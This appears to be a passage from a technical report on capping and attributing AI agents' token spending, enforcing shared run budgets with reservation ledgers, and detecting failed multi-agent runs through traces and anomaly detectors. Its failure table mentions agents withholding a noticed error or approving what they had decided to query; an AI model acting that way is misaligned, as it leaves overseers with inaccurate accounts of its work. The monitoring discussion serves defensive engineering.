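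Published accounts of company spending limits mostly concern employees who use coding agents, and few describe systems that run unattended. The best-known limit is Uber's. According to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), each employee may spend $1,500 a month on tokens for each AI coding tool, and spending on one tool doesn't reduce the allowance for another. Uber set the cap after using up its 2026 budget for such tools in four months. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had used an internal leaderboard to encourage employees to use them. Employees can follow their spending on a dashboard and may exceed the cap with permission, according to The American Bazaar.

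The cap prevents one person's agent from running up an unlimited bill, but it does little to limit the company's total. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calculated that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year. A thousand such engineers could spend $3 million a month without anyone exceeding a cap. The cap also takes effect only when the month's allowance is gone, so one agent stuck in a loop could use it up in an afternoon and leave the engineer without the tool until someone approved more.

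The largest reported sum is half a billion dollars in one month. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) quotes an AI consultant who said a client spent that much after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. Axios names neither the consultant nor the client. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, attributes spending of $500 million in one month to Amazon, but the Axios report gives no basis for that identification. At Uber's cap for a single tool, it would take about 333,000 employees to spend that much. This is possible for a very large employer, but the claim rests on one anonymous account.

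Lichtenberg mainly describes a much smaller overrun with clearer details. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, paid for his coding agent from a prepaid balance that refilled itself by $1,000 whenever it ran out. He checked his phone during dinner and found that a weekend's session had cost him $1,000. A prepaid balance is normally a hard limit because the agent stops when the money runs out, but the automatic refill removed that limit. Many Maxio employees had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had exempted himself.

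The head of security at Domino Data Lab, a software company, told IT Brew that he and the finance chief had set an annual budget, divided it by month, and given each team and employee a share based on the value they were expected to add. Employees can approve more spending for themselves, so the individual shares are closer to soft limits.

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, objects to flat budgets. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026), he called them "a bit of a silly way of doing things" because an employee who turns $1,000 into $10,000 should get more to spend. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same amount, but adjusting budgets this way requires the company to know what the spending earned. An agent stuck in a loop earns nothing, and a hard limit can stop it before anyone has measured its value. Ramp itself has a rule of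 this kind. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that employees may not use the most expensive models for certain recurring overnight tasks, such as a daily news briefing.

Ramp's data suggest that few companies have a large AI bill. In October 2026 the median business on its platform spent $16.32 per employee on AI, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The top 10 percent spent $801, and the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. The top 1 percent accounts for 80 percent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These figures cover only Ramp's customers, who may differ from other businesses.

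Monthly limits are hard to set for the companies that spend the most on AI because their costs jump. Ramp (2026) reported in April that these companies' AI costs rose by 50 percent or more in about one month in four. If such a company limited each month's spending to one and a half times the previous month's, it would reach the limit about three times a year, often because of legitimate work.

Spending then slowed in the second half of the year. UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that token spending grew 42 percent in July and 1.5 percent over the next two months. Total AI spending rose 1.65 percent in October, when the average token price fell 21 percent. Employee limits may have contributed to the slowdown, but Kharazian points mainly to falling prices, and companies were also moving work to cheaper models. The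 data can't show how much the limits saved.

Use also follows the working week. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reproduces results from a Ramp note of December 1. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5 percent share for ordinary card transactions. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work. The pattern is weaker evidence about systems like the invoice example, which might also run only on business days. Because Sunday's use is less than half the daily average, a flat daily limit that suits a Tuesday lets a runaway agent spend far more on a Sunday before anything stops it.

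### Attributing token charges

A team's spending limit works only if the company knows which team caused each charge. That is difficult when teams share an account and providers describe their charges differently, some in tokens and others in prepaid credits. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for managing technology costs, maintains a common format for billing data, the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification (FOCUS).

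FOCUS records every charge in the same columns. For a million input tokens, two columns give the quantity and the unit, and others identify the model and its price. If the provider charges in credits, the columns show both the price in credits and the amount billed in ordinary currency. Tags can link a charge to a team or project, and other columns record how the provider divided a shared charge. The accounting and purchasing departments could then share a model account and still have separate monthly limits.

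Large companies have begun to adopt the format. Shawn Alpay of the FinOps Foundation told SiliconANGLE (2026) that about 68 percent of organizations spending at least $100 million a year were either using FOCUS data or experimenting with it.

Operators cannot use FOCUS billing data to enforce a per-run spending limit. Each charge covers an hour or a day, and the loop that Mandiant described did its damage in less than an hour. FOCUS also has no column for a run, so the operator has to keep its own record of which run made each call.

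The Tokenomics Foundation is working on some of the remaining gaps. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in August with 30 members, including IBM, JPMorganChase, Oracle and SAP. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are not on the published list, although a billing standard depends on data from model providers. The new foundation plans more detailed reporting of token costs in FOCUS version 1.5 and a standard method for calculating the full cost of a call, including storage, databases and other services. An operator could use that figure to set limits that cover an agent's cloud charges as well as its tokens.

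## Enforcing one budget across many agents

A run limit works only if every agent in the run counts its spending against the same total and no two agents can claim the same money. Checking the budget before every call does not guarantee either condition.

### Three agents and the same fifty cents

Suppose a run has spent $1.50 of its $2 limit when its orchestrating agent starts three sub-agents at once, each about to make a $0.40 call. Each sub-agent first reads the ledger, the shared record of the run's spending, and finds $0.50 left, so all three make their calls. The run ends at $1.50 + 3 × $0.40 = $2.70, 35 percent over the limit, although every check was correct when it was made.

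The fault comes from the delay between checking the budget and recording the cost. A model call can take seconds or minutes, and its cost reaches the ledger only when it ends. Until then, every agent that checks sees the same $0.50. The overrun grows with the number of agents, and twenty sub-agents would take the run to $9.50.

*Cost budgeting*, the documentation for a library that limits model spending, describes a check of this kind. Before each call, the library adds the call's highest possible cost to the recorded total and compares the sum with the limit. It does not reserve that amount, and it records the actual cost only after the model responds. By default, it keeps its records in a single program's memory. Developers can substitute a store that several machines share, but the store reads a total and adds to it in separate operations, so another agent can still read the old total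 between the two.

### Reserving money before the call

The remedy is to set the money aside before making the call:

1. Estimate the most the call could cost, using the size of the prompt, the cap on output tokens and any tool fees.
2. Ask the ledger to reserve that amount. The ledger checks the budget and records the reservation in one atomic operation, meaning that no other request can take effect partway through it.
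3. If the amount does not fit, refuse the call.
4. Otherwise, make the call.
5. Record the true cost from the token counts in the provider's response.
6. Release the rest of the reservation.

If B is the limit, S the amount spent, R the total of open reservations and e the new estimate, the ledger accepts a reservation only when:

S + R + e ≤ B

In the example, the first sub-agent's request brings the total to $1.50 + $0 + $0.40 = $1.90, so the ledger accepts it. The second and third requests would each bring it to $1.50 + $0.40 + $0.40 = $2.30, so the ledger refuses both. The run ends at $1.90. If the accepted call costs only $0.25, the ledger releases the other $0.15. A refused sub-agent can wait for the ledger to release money, ask for a shorter answer to lower its estimate, or report back without a result.

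As long as no call costs more than its reservation, S + R never exceeds B, whatever order the agents act in.

A ledger also has to handle crashes and lost messages. If an agent crashes after reserving money for a call, the money stays reserved, and repeated crashes gradually use up the run's budget. If the ledger's reply gets lost, the agent may repeat the request and reserve the money twice. runcycles' *Cycles Protocol*, a design for a reservation service, addresses these problems by giving every reservation an expiry time (30 seconds in its example) and an idempotency key, a label that lets the ledger recognize a repeated request. In the example, an agent reserves $0.005 for a call, reports an actual cost of $0.0042, and gets the difference back automatically. The expiry time needs to be longer than the slowest call, or the ledger may release money that a running call is about to spend.

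### Khan's tests of the fault

Khan, whose catalog of overruns appears earlier, reproduced the fault with real calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. In each trial, three sub-agents started at the same time under a shared budget of $0.0006. Each call cost $0.00023, so the budget covered two calls but not three. In the first version, each agent checked an ordinary Python counter before its call and updated it afterward, and the agents overspent in all 30 trials.

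Khan then tried three designs that reserve money before spending it, one of them at two budget sizes. None overspent in any trial. Two of the designs used a lock, which makes agents take turns checking the budget and reserving from it.

| Design | Budget | Calls made, of three | Mean spending | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter, no lock | $0.0006 | 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
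| Python counter with a lock | $0.0006 | 1 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | $0.0006 | 0 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split in three | $0.0010 | 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | $0.0006 | 1 | $0.00001 | 0 of 30 |

The last design spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt. He also set the model to respond almost identically every time, so 30 failures out of 30 show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice. At other budget sizes, the counter without a lock overspent exactly when three calls cost more than the budget. A company with generous budgets could therefore run faulty code for months without noticing.

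The safe designs made fewer calls. Each call reserved $0.00031, about a third more than its true cost. Two reservations came to $0.00062, just over the $0.0006 budget, so the locked counter allowed only one call, although the budget would have covered the true cost of two. Splitting the budget among three agents left each with $0.0002, less than one reservation, so no agent made a call.

In Python, a programmer who forgets the lock gets a program that runs and overspends. Khan's own library catches this mistake before the program runs. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Once an agent hands part of its budget to a sub-agent, it no longer owns that part, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it twice.

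Khan acknowledges that this protection is narrow. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked just as well. The library works only inside one running program, and none of the 21 projects in his catalog is written in Rust. Most operators would get the same result from a correctly locked counter if every call goes through it.

### What caution costs

The estimate has to be an upper limit, so it is usually too high. Khan's default method counts the prompt's bytes instead of its tokens. This is quick, but a token usually covers several bytes, so the result can be several times too high. The method also assumes that the model will generate as many tokens as the cap allows, which seldom happens.

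Khan says the default method reserves four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of very high estimates pulled up the mean. Over-reserving matters most when many agents share a small budget. Suppose each call costs $0.10 and the system reserves $0.50 for it. A $2 budget would pay for 20 calls but allows only four at a time. If the agents make their calls one after another, the ledger refuses the next call once the run has spent $1.60, leaving $0.40 unused.

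More accurate estimates waste less of the budget. When Khan's method was adjusted using past calls, its median estimate was 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The 20-call invoice run would take an extra 19 to 35 seconds if the calls ran in sequence, a delay that an accounts department would hardly notice but a chatbot user would.

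### When a call costs more than its reservation

The method works only if the estimate is high enough. Khan warns that it fails for reasoning models when the provider bills for hidden reasoning tokens that the output cap does not cover. He puts these at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer.

For example, suppose a run has spent $1.50 of its $2 budget. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, an agent might reserve $0.40 of the remaining $0.50 for an answer of up to 8,000 tokens. If the provider also bills for 30,000 reasoning tokens outside that cap, the call costs another $1.50. The run would then end at $3.40, even though every ledger step was carried out correctly.

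Khan's warning does not apply to some provider settings, such as OpenAI's output cap, which covers reasoning as well as the visible answer. An operator needs to check what each model's cap includes before relying on it. Where the cap leaves out reasoning, Khan recommends using the provider's control over reasoning length as the main limit and adding a large allowance to each reservation. The allowance makes overestimates worse. He saw reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on tasks with extended reasoning.

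The ledger can also be wrong after a call, because it relies on the usage the provider reports. Khan cites software bugs that left usage figures missing or wrong, and notes that a client that cancels a response partway may never receive the final count. To measure the effect, he simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of underreporting, with a budget of $0.02 per session. With accurate reports, no session overspent. When the reports showed half the true cost, 666 sessions overspent, with a mean overrun of 13.9 percent. When they showed a fifth of the true cost, every session overspent, by an average of 138 percent.

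In a simulation, checking the actual bill after every third call reduced the average overrun in that last case to 23 percent. Providers may not publish bills quickly enough for such frequent checks. Comparing the ledger with the bill less often would still reveal that the ledger had been wrong, but only after the money had been spent.

### Giving each agent its own share

A shared budget goes to whichever agents request it first. When Khan added his library to Rig, a Rust framework for agents, four sub-agents shared a budget of 5 cents. They spent 4 cents in total, but one made 11 calls and another made only two. If the agent that made two calls had the more important task, the run could have failed despite staying within budget.

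The alternative is for the orchestrating agent to divide its budget before delegating. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose giving each agent a written contract with seven parts. For the matching agent in the invoice example, a contract might look like this:

| Part of the contract | Invented example for the matching agent |
|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's name and a folder of twelve invoices |
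| Output | A list with the status of each invoice |
| Skills | Searching purchase orders and delivery records |
| Resources | 200,000 tokens, 20 model calls and $1 |
| Time | Ten minutes |
| Success criteria | Every invoice has a status and a supporting record |
| Termination conditions | A resource runs out, time runs out, or an operator cancels |

A contract starts as a draft and becomes active when the agent begins work. It ends when the agent meets the success criteria, uses up a resource or runs out of time, or when someone cancels it. The contract also lists the permitted skills, so the matching agent cannot use the payment tools, however much money it has left.

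An agent that delegates writes contracts for its sub-agents, and their budgets together may not exceed its own:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B

The same rule applies to tokens, searches and every other resource, at every level of delegation. An agent can start any number of sub-agents, but doing so doesn't increase the total budget.

Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10 to 15 percent of the budget for coordination and surprises. Reserving 10 percent of a $4 budget leaves $3.60 to share. If the orchestrating agent estimates that matching will take three times as much work as payment, it allocates $2.70 to the matching agent and $0.90 to the payment agent. If the matching agent finishes after spending $1.50, its unused $1.20 goes into the $0.40 reserve, which the payment agent can draw on if its own share runs low.

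Dividing the budget prevents the concurrency fault among sub-agents, since no two draw on the same money, but one agent can run out while another holds money it doesn't need. Another agent can use the unused $1.20 only if the matching agent finishes first.

An individual agent can still exceed its share. Ye and Tan acknowledge that their system cannot stop a single expensive call from going over a budget and can only block the next call.

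### Four experiments with contracts

Ye and Tan tested the framework in four experiments, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. They tested the rule for dividing budgets in only one of those experiments.

In that experiment, three agents worked on 50 research topics, with one gathering material, the next analyzing it, and the last writing a report. They shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations of the rule in 50 trials, but this means only that the shares never added up to more than the total. In one trial, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Because the agents worked one after another, the trials could not have shown what happens when several spend at once.

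Other models assigned the quality scores. The variance of these scores was 26.7 times lower with contracts than without them, but much of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract. Excluding that run, the variance was only 1.4 times lower.

The largest saving came from an experiment on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code and another tested it, sending it back for revision if necessary. Each pair of agents tried every problem with and without a contract:

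| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | none | 50,000 |
| Maximum number of rounds | 6 | 3 |
| Mean tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean number of rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 42 of 70 | 37 of 70 |

The contract cut token use by 90 percent, but the 50,000-token limit probably contributed little. Agents with contracts used 3,461 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so few could have come near the limit. The savings more likely came from the lower cap on rounds or from the prompts telling the agents how much budget they had left. Ye and Tan changed all three at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects.

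The contract may also have made the agents less successful. They solved five fewer problems, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a sample of 70 problems is too small to rule out a real loss of several percentage points.

Another experiment gave agents 50 logic puzzles under three types of contract. Agents solved 70 percent of the puzzles with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, 76 percent with 60 seconds and a little reasoning, and 86 percent with 90 seconds and more reasoning. Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but the time limits explain much of it. With the 30-second limit, 26 percent of attempts ran out of time, compared with 10 percent with the 90-second limit. If every timeout counted as a failure, agents gave wrong answers to 4 percent of the puzzles in both conditions.

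The last experiment used 24 tasks in which an agent had to write messages during a crisis. Contracts with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds reduced token use by 23 percent without a significant change in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it. The agent with a contract completed the same task, which suggests that a limit on rounds can help an agent finish a task as well as reduce its token use.

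The experiments therefore support limiting rounds more strongly than the formal rule for dividing money. The rule is still sound because it is simple arithmetic, but it needs budget reservations to keep each agent's actual spending within its share.

### Two processes that each had the full budget

Microsoft found a simpler fault while testing TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of a run. A research agent searched the web and sent its findings to a summarizing agent, which ran as a separate process. The run had a $2 budget and a shared run identifier, but each process kept its own count of spending, starting from zero, so together they could spend $4. The system passed every test because each process stayed within $2 by its own count.

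This could have happened even if the agents had run at different times. Even perfect locks inside each process would not have given the summarizing agent access to the research agent's spending. Microsoft fixed the fault by moving the count to one ledger that both processes read and update.

TokenOps places a wrapper, a thin layer of code, around the program that calls the model. Before each call, the wrapper checks how much the run has spent and applies fixed rules, without using a model to make the decisions.

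TokenOps first tries to keep a run going at lower cost by changing its next call. At about 80 percent of the budget, it can switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt, or tell the agent to answer with the information it already has. If the next call's highest possible cost exceeds the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the output cap or halts the run. It always halts a run that reaches the limit. Other rules detect repeated actions, oversized tool results and too many calls at once. Microsoft treats halting as the last resort because stopping a healthy run causes the kind of outage the controls should prevent.

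The concurrency fault can remain even with a shared ledger. By default, each process reads a local copy of the count and reports its actual spending to the shared ledger just after the call. This saves a network request, but processes that start calls together can all work from an old total. Operators can choose to have every process read the shared ledger before each call, but the ledger must still check the budget and reserve the spending in one operation. In Microsoft's published code sample, the wrapper checks the budget and then records the call in the ledger, so two processes could both proceed unless the second step checks the budget again.

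### Whether a run under the cap was a success

Microsoft compared TokenOps with no cost controls in 27 trials, using two existing agent systems, browser-use and MetaGPT:

| | No controls | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost per run | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Total cost of 27 runs | $1.839 | $0.388 |
| "Within-cap success" | 18 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The 79 percent reduction in cost is a real saving on these tasks, though the sample is small and Microsoft chose the scenarios for its own product. The baseline also had no controls, and a simple cap on the number of calls might have saved much of the same money.

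The improvement in success is harder to interpret because Microsoft defines success as the share of runs that finish under the cap. An uncontrolled run that gives the right answer but exceeds the cap counts as a failure, while a controlled run that switches to a weaker model and answers from incomplete information can count as a success. The measure therefore favors whichever system enforces the cap and is little evidence of whether the answers were correct.

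Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps cannot determine whether an answer is correct, and that judging whether the money was well spent would require another layer, which Microsoft has not built. Tasks with checkable answers allow better tests. Zhang and colleagues required an exact answer, and Ye and Tan ran the code their agents wrote. By that stricter standard, Ye and Tan's agents did slightly worse with a contract, a loss that Microsoft's measure could have missed.

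To test TokenOps, an operator could have someone grade the answers without knowing which system produced them, then divide the total cost by the number of correct answers. The operator should also count how many healthy runs TokenOps halts, a figure Microsoft has not yet reported.

### Provider limits, gateways and run ledgers

A company can enforce a run budget through the model provider, a gateway, or its own ledger. A gateway is a server that forwards every call from the company's agents to one or more model providers.

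Providers have traditionally limited spending by account or project, which is too broad to cap a single run. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a narrower limit for agents that run on its platform. The operator sets a dollar amount when creating a session, and all the agents in that session share it. The budget covers tokens, web searches and running time, which is charged at $0.08 an hour. Usage is counted at list prices, so a customer with a negotiated discount will be billed less than the limit when the session reaches it.

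Anthropic checks the session's recorded cost before each model request and lets requests in progress finish, so a session can exceed its budget by up to one request per thread, Anthropic's term for an agent working within the session. In Anthropic's example, a session with a 50-cent budget stops at 53 cents. In the earlier case of three agents, with $1.50 recorded against a $2 limit, all three could start their $0.40 requests, and the session would end at $2.70, the same as with no reservations. To be sure of staying under $2, the operator would have to set the limit at $0.80, which leaves room for three $0.40 requests.

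When a session reaches its limit, Anthropic pauses it and keeps its history. The session still accepts the results of tool calls already in progress, and it continues automatically if the operator raises or removes the limit. Pausing suits the invoice run better than a hard stop, because the payment agent can resume after someone has checked which payments went through. The limit applies to each session separately, so a company that schedules repeated sessions still needs a daily limit.

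A gateway can cover calls to several providers, but it needs a way to identify which calls belong together. Microsoft's *The economics of agent optimization* describes a gateway in Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. The gateway limits each project's tokens per minute and total tokens, and refuses requests that exceed either limit. But one runaway agent could use up the project's allowance and block every other run in the project.

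LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, can set budgets for keys (the credentials that programs use to make calls), users, teams and agents (*Budgets, Rate Limits*). Microsoft argues that gateways have access to individual requests but not to the run they belong to. This is only partly true of LiteLLM, which can set a dollar limit for a whole agent session if every call carries the same session identifier (*Agent Iteration Budgets*). If a sub-agent leaves out the identifier or uses a new one, the gateway can't count its spending toward the right session.

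For these session budgets, LiteLLM checks recorded spending before each call and adds the cost after a successful response. This suggests that several agents could pass the check together, before any of their costs are recorded. Khan found a related weakness even when calls ran one at a time. In a retry loop with a $0.02 budget, a LiteLLM gateway that counted costs after each call overspent in all 30 runs because it allowed the call that crossed the limit. Khan's library refused that call and never overspent.

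Large companies often run several copies of a gateway to handle their traffic, and delays in sharing spending data between them can allow larger overruns. By default, LiteLLM writes spending to its database every 10 seconds. For budgets on individual models, spending recorded by one copy may take about 20 seconds to reach another if they have no faster shared store. The loop that Mandiant described spent $50,000 in under an hour, an average of at least $278 every 20 seconds.

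A run ledger can combine spending from several providers and refuse a call before it starts, but it counts only the calls that go through it. Docker's agent software applies one budget per run to the agents' ordinary calls, sub-agents, tasks that one agent transfers to another, and model calls that summarize a long history. Including the summary calls matters because they can also cause overruns, as in the Claude Code loop that cost one user $235.

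| | What it can see | When it acts | Without a current shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's session budget | Tokens, searches and running time on Anthropic's platform | Before the next request, after up to one excess request per agent | Anthropic runs both the record and the models |
| LiteLLM gateway | Calls that go through it, by key, user, team or session | Before the next call, using recorded spending | Without a database, it ignores the global limit and continues |
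| TokenOps ledger | Calls that go through its wrapper, by run | Before a call, using its highest possible cost | Continues from a local copy, or refuses calls under the strict setting |

These limits work best together. If a programmer's code calls the model without going through the wrapper, the run ledger misses the call, but the provider's account limit still applies. That limit doesn't cover what the run spends with other providers or on the company's own databases.

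### When the ledger is unreachable

An operator has to decide in advance what happens when an agent can't reach the ledger. The system can fail open and keep making calls without counting them properly, or fail closed and refuse calls until the ledger is available again.

LiteLLM's gateway does not enforce its global limit when it runs without a database. It logs one warning at startup and then forwards requests past the limit, so an operator who misses the warning may believe the limit is in force.

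Failing closed protects the budget but makes the ledger a point of failure for every agent. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoice runs a day, an hour without the ledger would interrupt about 417 runs and cost $833, at $2 of staff time each. If there are five runaway runs a day and each spends $41.60 before ending by itself, an hour of failing open would cost about $9 on average. That average leaves out rare, large losses such as Mandiant's $50,000 loop, so failing open makes sense only if another limit, such as one on the provider account, would stop a loss of that size.

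Khan outlines a compromise that he has not yet tested. The ledger gives each agent a lease, a reservation large enough for several calls. For a $2 run with three agents, the ledger could lease $0.50 to each and keep $0.50 back. If the ledger then became unreachable, the agents could continue working until they had used up their leases, spending no more than $1.50 in total during the outage. Larger leases would keep the agents working through longer outages but tie up more money with agents that might not need it.

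## Detecting runs that depart from their design

A spending limit can't catch a mistake in a run that costs the usual amount. The invoice run that paid for 120 units instead of 100 still cost about a dollar to execute. To notice such a mistake, an operator needs a record of what the agents did, a statement of what they should have done, and a way to compare the two.

### Traces and spans

The record is the trace. It consists of spans, each covering one operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start time, end time and details. Every span except the first also has a parent, the operation that caused it. A shortened trace of the invoice run might look like this:

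| Operation | Parent | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile one supplier's invoices | none | start, end, outcome |
| Orchestrating agent | the whole job | name, version |
| Matching agent | orchestrating agent | name, task received |
| Model call | matching agent | model, tokens, duration |
| Search of delivery records | matching agent | order number, result |
| Payment agent | orchestrating agent | list of approved invoices |
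| Bank transfer | payment agent | account, amount, bank's reply |

All these spans share one run identifier. When an agent hands work to another program, it has to send that identifier and the identifier of its own span. If the orchestrating agent leaves them out, the payment agent starts a new trace, and the operator sees two short traces that both look normal, with nothing linking the ten payments to their invoices.

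OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, is developing conventions for AI systems. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers metrics, spans for model calls and agents, and events that hold inputs and outputs. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines separate spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. A common format lets an operator combine traces from agents built with different software.

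The format is still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, five successive versions altered the part that covers AI. One renamed the field for the model's provider, and later ones added cached tokens, reasoning tokens and workflow spans. A detector that searches for an old field name may find nothing after an upgrade and raise no alarms. To avoid sudden breaks, OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing recording software not to change versions by default, so two agents in the same run may record the same fact under different names.

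Many traces also leave out information that matters for detection. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. It found that most recording methods cover individual model and tool calls well, but messages and hand-offs between agents less consistently. Fewer record an agent's reasoning or permissions. A trace of the payment agent might therefore show how much it paid and to whom, but not whether it had permission to pay that account.

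Most methods record activity from inside the agent's program. Others intercept calls at a gateway or in the operating system, where they can catch activity that the program fails to log. Outside recording usually lacks the context to show which agent made a call and for what task. Wang and colleagues found only a few methods that combine inside and outside recording.

### Writing down expected behavior

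A trace is only useful for detection if the operator knows what a good one looks like. For the invoice run, a written specification could start with four kinds of expectation:

| Expectation | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The matching agent may search purchase orders and delivery records. Only the payment agent may approve, pay or send e-mail. |
| Permitted hand-offs | The orchestrating agent may pass work to either sub-agent and receive results. The sub-agents may not contact each other. |
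| Step range | A run with twelve invoices makes 15 to 30 model calls. |
| Test of progress | After every five model calls by the matching agent, at least one more invoice has a final status. |

Like a spending limit, the step range has to depend on the size of the job. It also needs a minimum, because a run that settles twelve invoices in four calls is cheap but has probably skipped some records.

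When a job has no milestone that a program can check, the operator can look for repetition instead. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) describes a method that first searches the trace for a repeated pattern of calls, then compares the content of those calls to confirm that they are redundant. This method would flag three searches for the same missing record, but not twelve delivery searches for twelve different orders, because those repeat only in structure. It might still miss an agent that words each fruitless search differently.

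Operators can find some missing limits before any run starts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that checks an agent's source code for loops with no effective stopping mechanism. It translates code from different agent frameworks into a common form, builds a graph of which operations can lead to which others, and searches the graph for paths that return to a costly action without a limit. A search for ordinary loops in the code would miss those that agents create by handing work back and forth, as in GetOnStack's 11-day loop.

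### What rules about cost and loops miss

Operators can compare a trace with expected behavior in several ways, and each kind of detector has a different weakness:

| Detector | Input | Output | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Calls, hand-offs and counts | The rule that the run broke | Failures for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Statistical baseline | Counts, tokens and times | Distance from the usual value | Wrong work with ordinary numbers |
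| Model trained on normal runs | Many measurements, or the text of the run | An anomaly score | Failures that resemble normal runs |
| Sequence check | Tool calls in order | A step that is out of place | Wrong content in the right order |
| Language model that reads the trace | Text of the trace | A verdict, often with a reason | Facts that are not in the trace |

Fixed rules take the least computation to run and are the easiest to act on. An alarm that reads "matching agent called the bank" needs no explanation. Zhang and colleagues' limit on prompt growth is also a fixed rule, and it can catch an overlong history before the bill becomes large.

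Many failures break no rule about cost or repetition. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a classification by Cemri and colleagues, contains 14 kinds of failure. As Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, summarize it, they concern the design of the system, misalignment between agents, and checking of the work. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, list many of them by name. Applied to the invoice run, some would look like this:

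| MAST failure | What could happen in the invoice run | Would a cost or loop rule catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | The matching agent searches for the same record 40 times | Yes |
| Premature termination | The run ends with five invoices unchecked | Only if the rule has a minimum |
| Information withholding | The matching agent notices a wrong quantity but leaves it out of its list | No |
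| Ignored input | The payment agent pays an invoice marked as a duplicate | No |
| Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent decides to query an invoice, then approves it | No |
| Incorrect verification | The orchestrating agent checks the payments and overlooks an error | No |

The last four can happen in a run with the usual number of calls and cost. Rules written for the job would catch some of them. A short program could compare every payment with the matching agent's list and block any invoice marked as a duplicate. It would miss the wrong quantity that the matching agent left out, unless it also compared the invoice with the delivery record.

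### Statistical baselines and models of normal runs

The simplest statistical baseline measures how far a run lies from the average:

z = (value for this run − average) / standard deviation

Suppose runs with twelve invoices make 20 model calls on average, with a standard deviation of 3. An alarm set at three standard deviations from the average would go off for runs with more than 29 calls or fewer than 11. Costs often include a few very high values that inflate the standard deviation, so a percentile of past runs' costs may be a better threshold.

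A baseline for one measurement misses unusual combinations. Making 15 calls or processing 200 invoices may be normal, but processing 200 invoices with only 15 calls is suspicious. Some methods therefore learn from many measurements at once. Support vector data description (SVDD) fits a boundary around normal runs and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to runs that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

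Such methods need suitable measurements. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, converted the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaged the lists for the whole run. He measured detection by precision, the share of alarms that are true, and recall, the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

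On data averaged across each run's steps, an isolation forest scored only 0.53, and the best of three simple methods scored 0.69. Averaging hides a single bad step, which contributes only a twentieth of the result in a 20-step run. Advani's model, which processes the steps in order and compares them with the task, scored 0.92 on the same test. Its score fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of eleven or more. A language model created the test's anomalies by inserting wrong steps into good runs, and these may be easier to detect than natural failures.

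### The IBM study

The most detailed comparison of statistical methods for multi-agent traces comes mainly from IBM Research. For *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected traces from two systems, a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. They changed the user's request, the agents' instructions and the underlying model to get varied behavior.

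They extracted 16 features from each trace, in five groups: tokens, delays, the path through agents and tools, the prompts and their context, and the model version. They used 70 percent of the traces for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for testing. The methods needed different amounts of labeled data:

| Method | What it learns from | Accuracy, stock assistant | Accuracy, research assistant |
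|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labeled normal and anomalous runs | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| SVDD | Normal runs | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Isolation forest | Normal runs | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| K-means clustering | Unlabeled runs | 85.3% | 83.0% |

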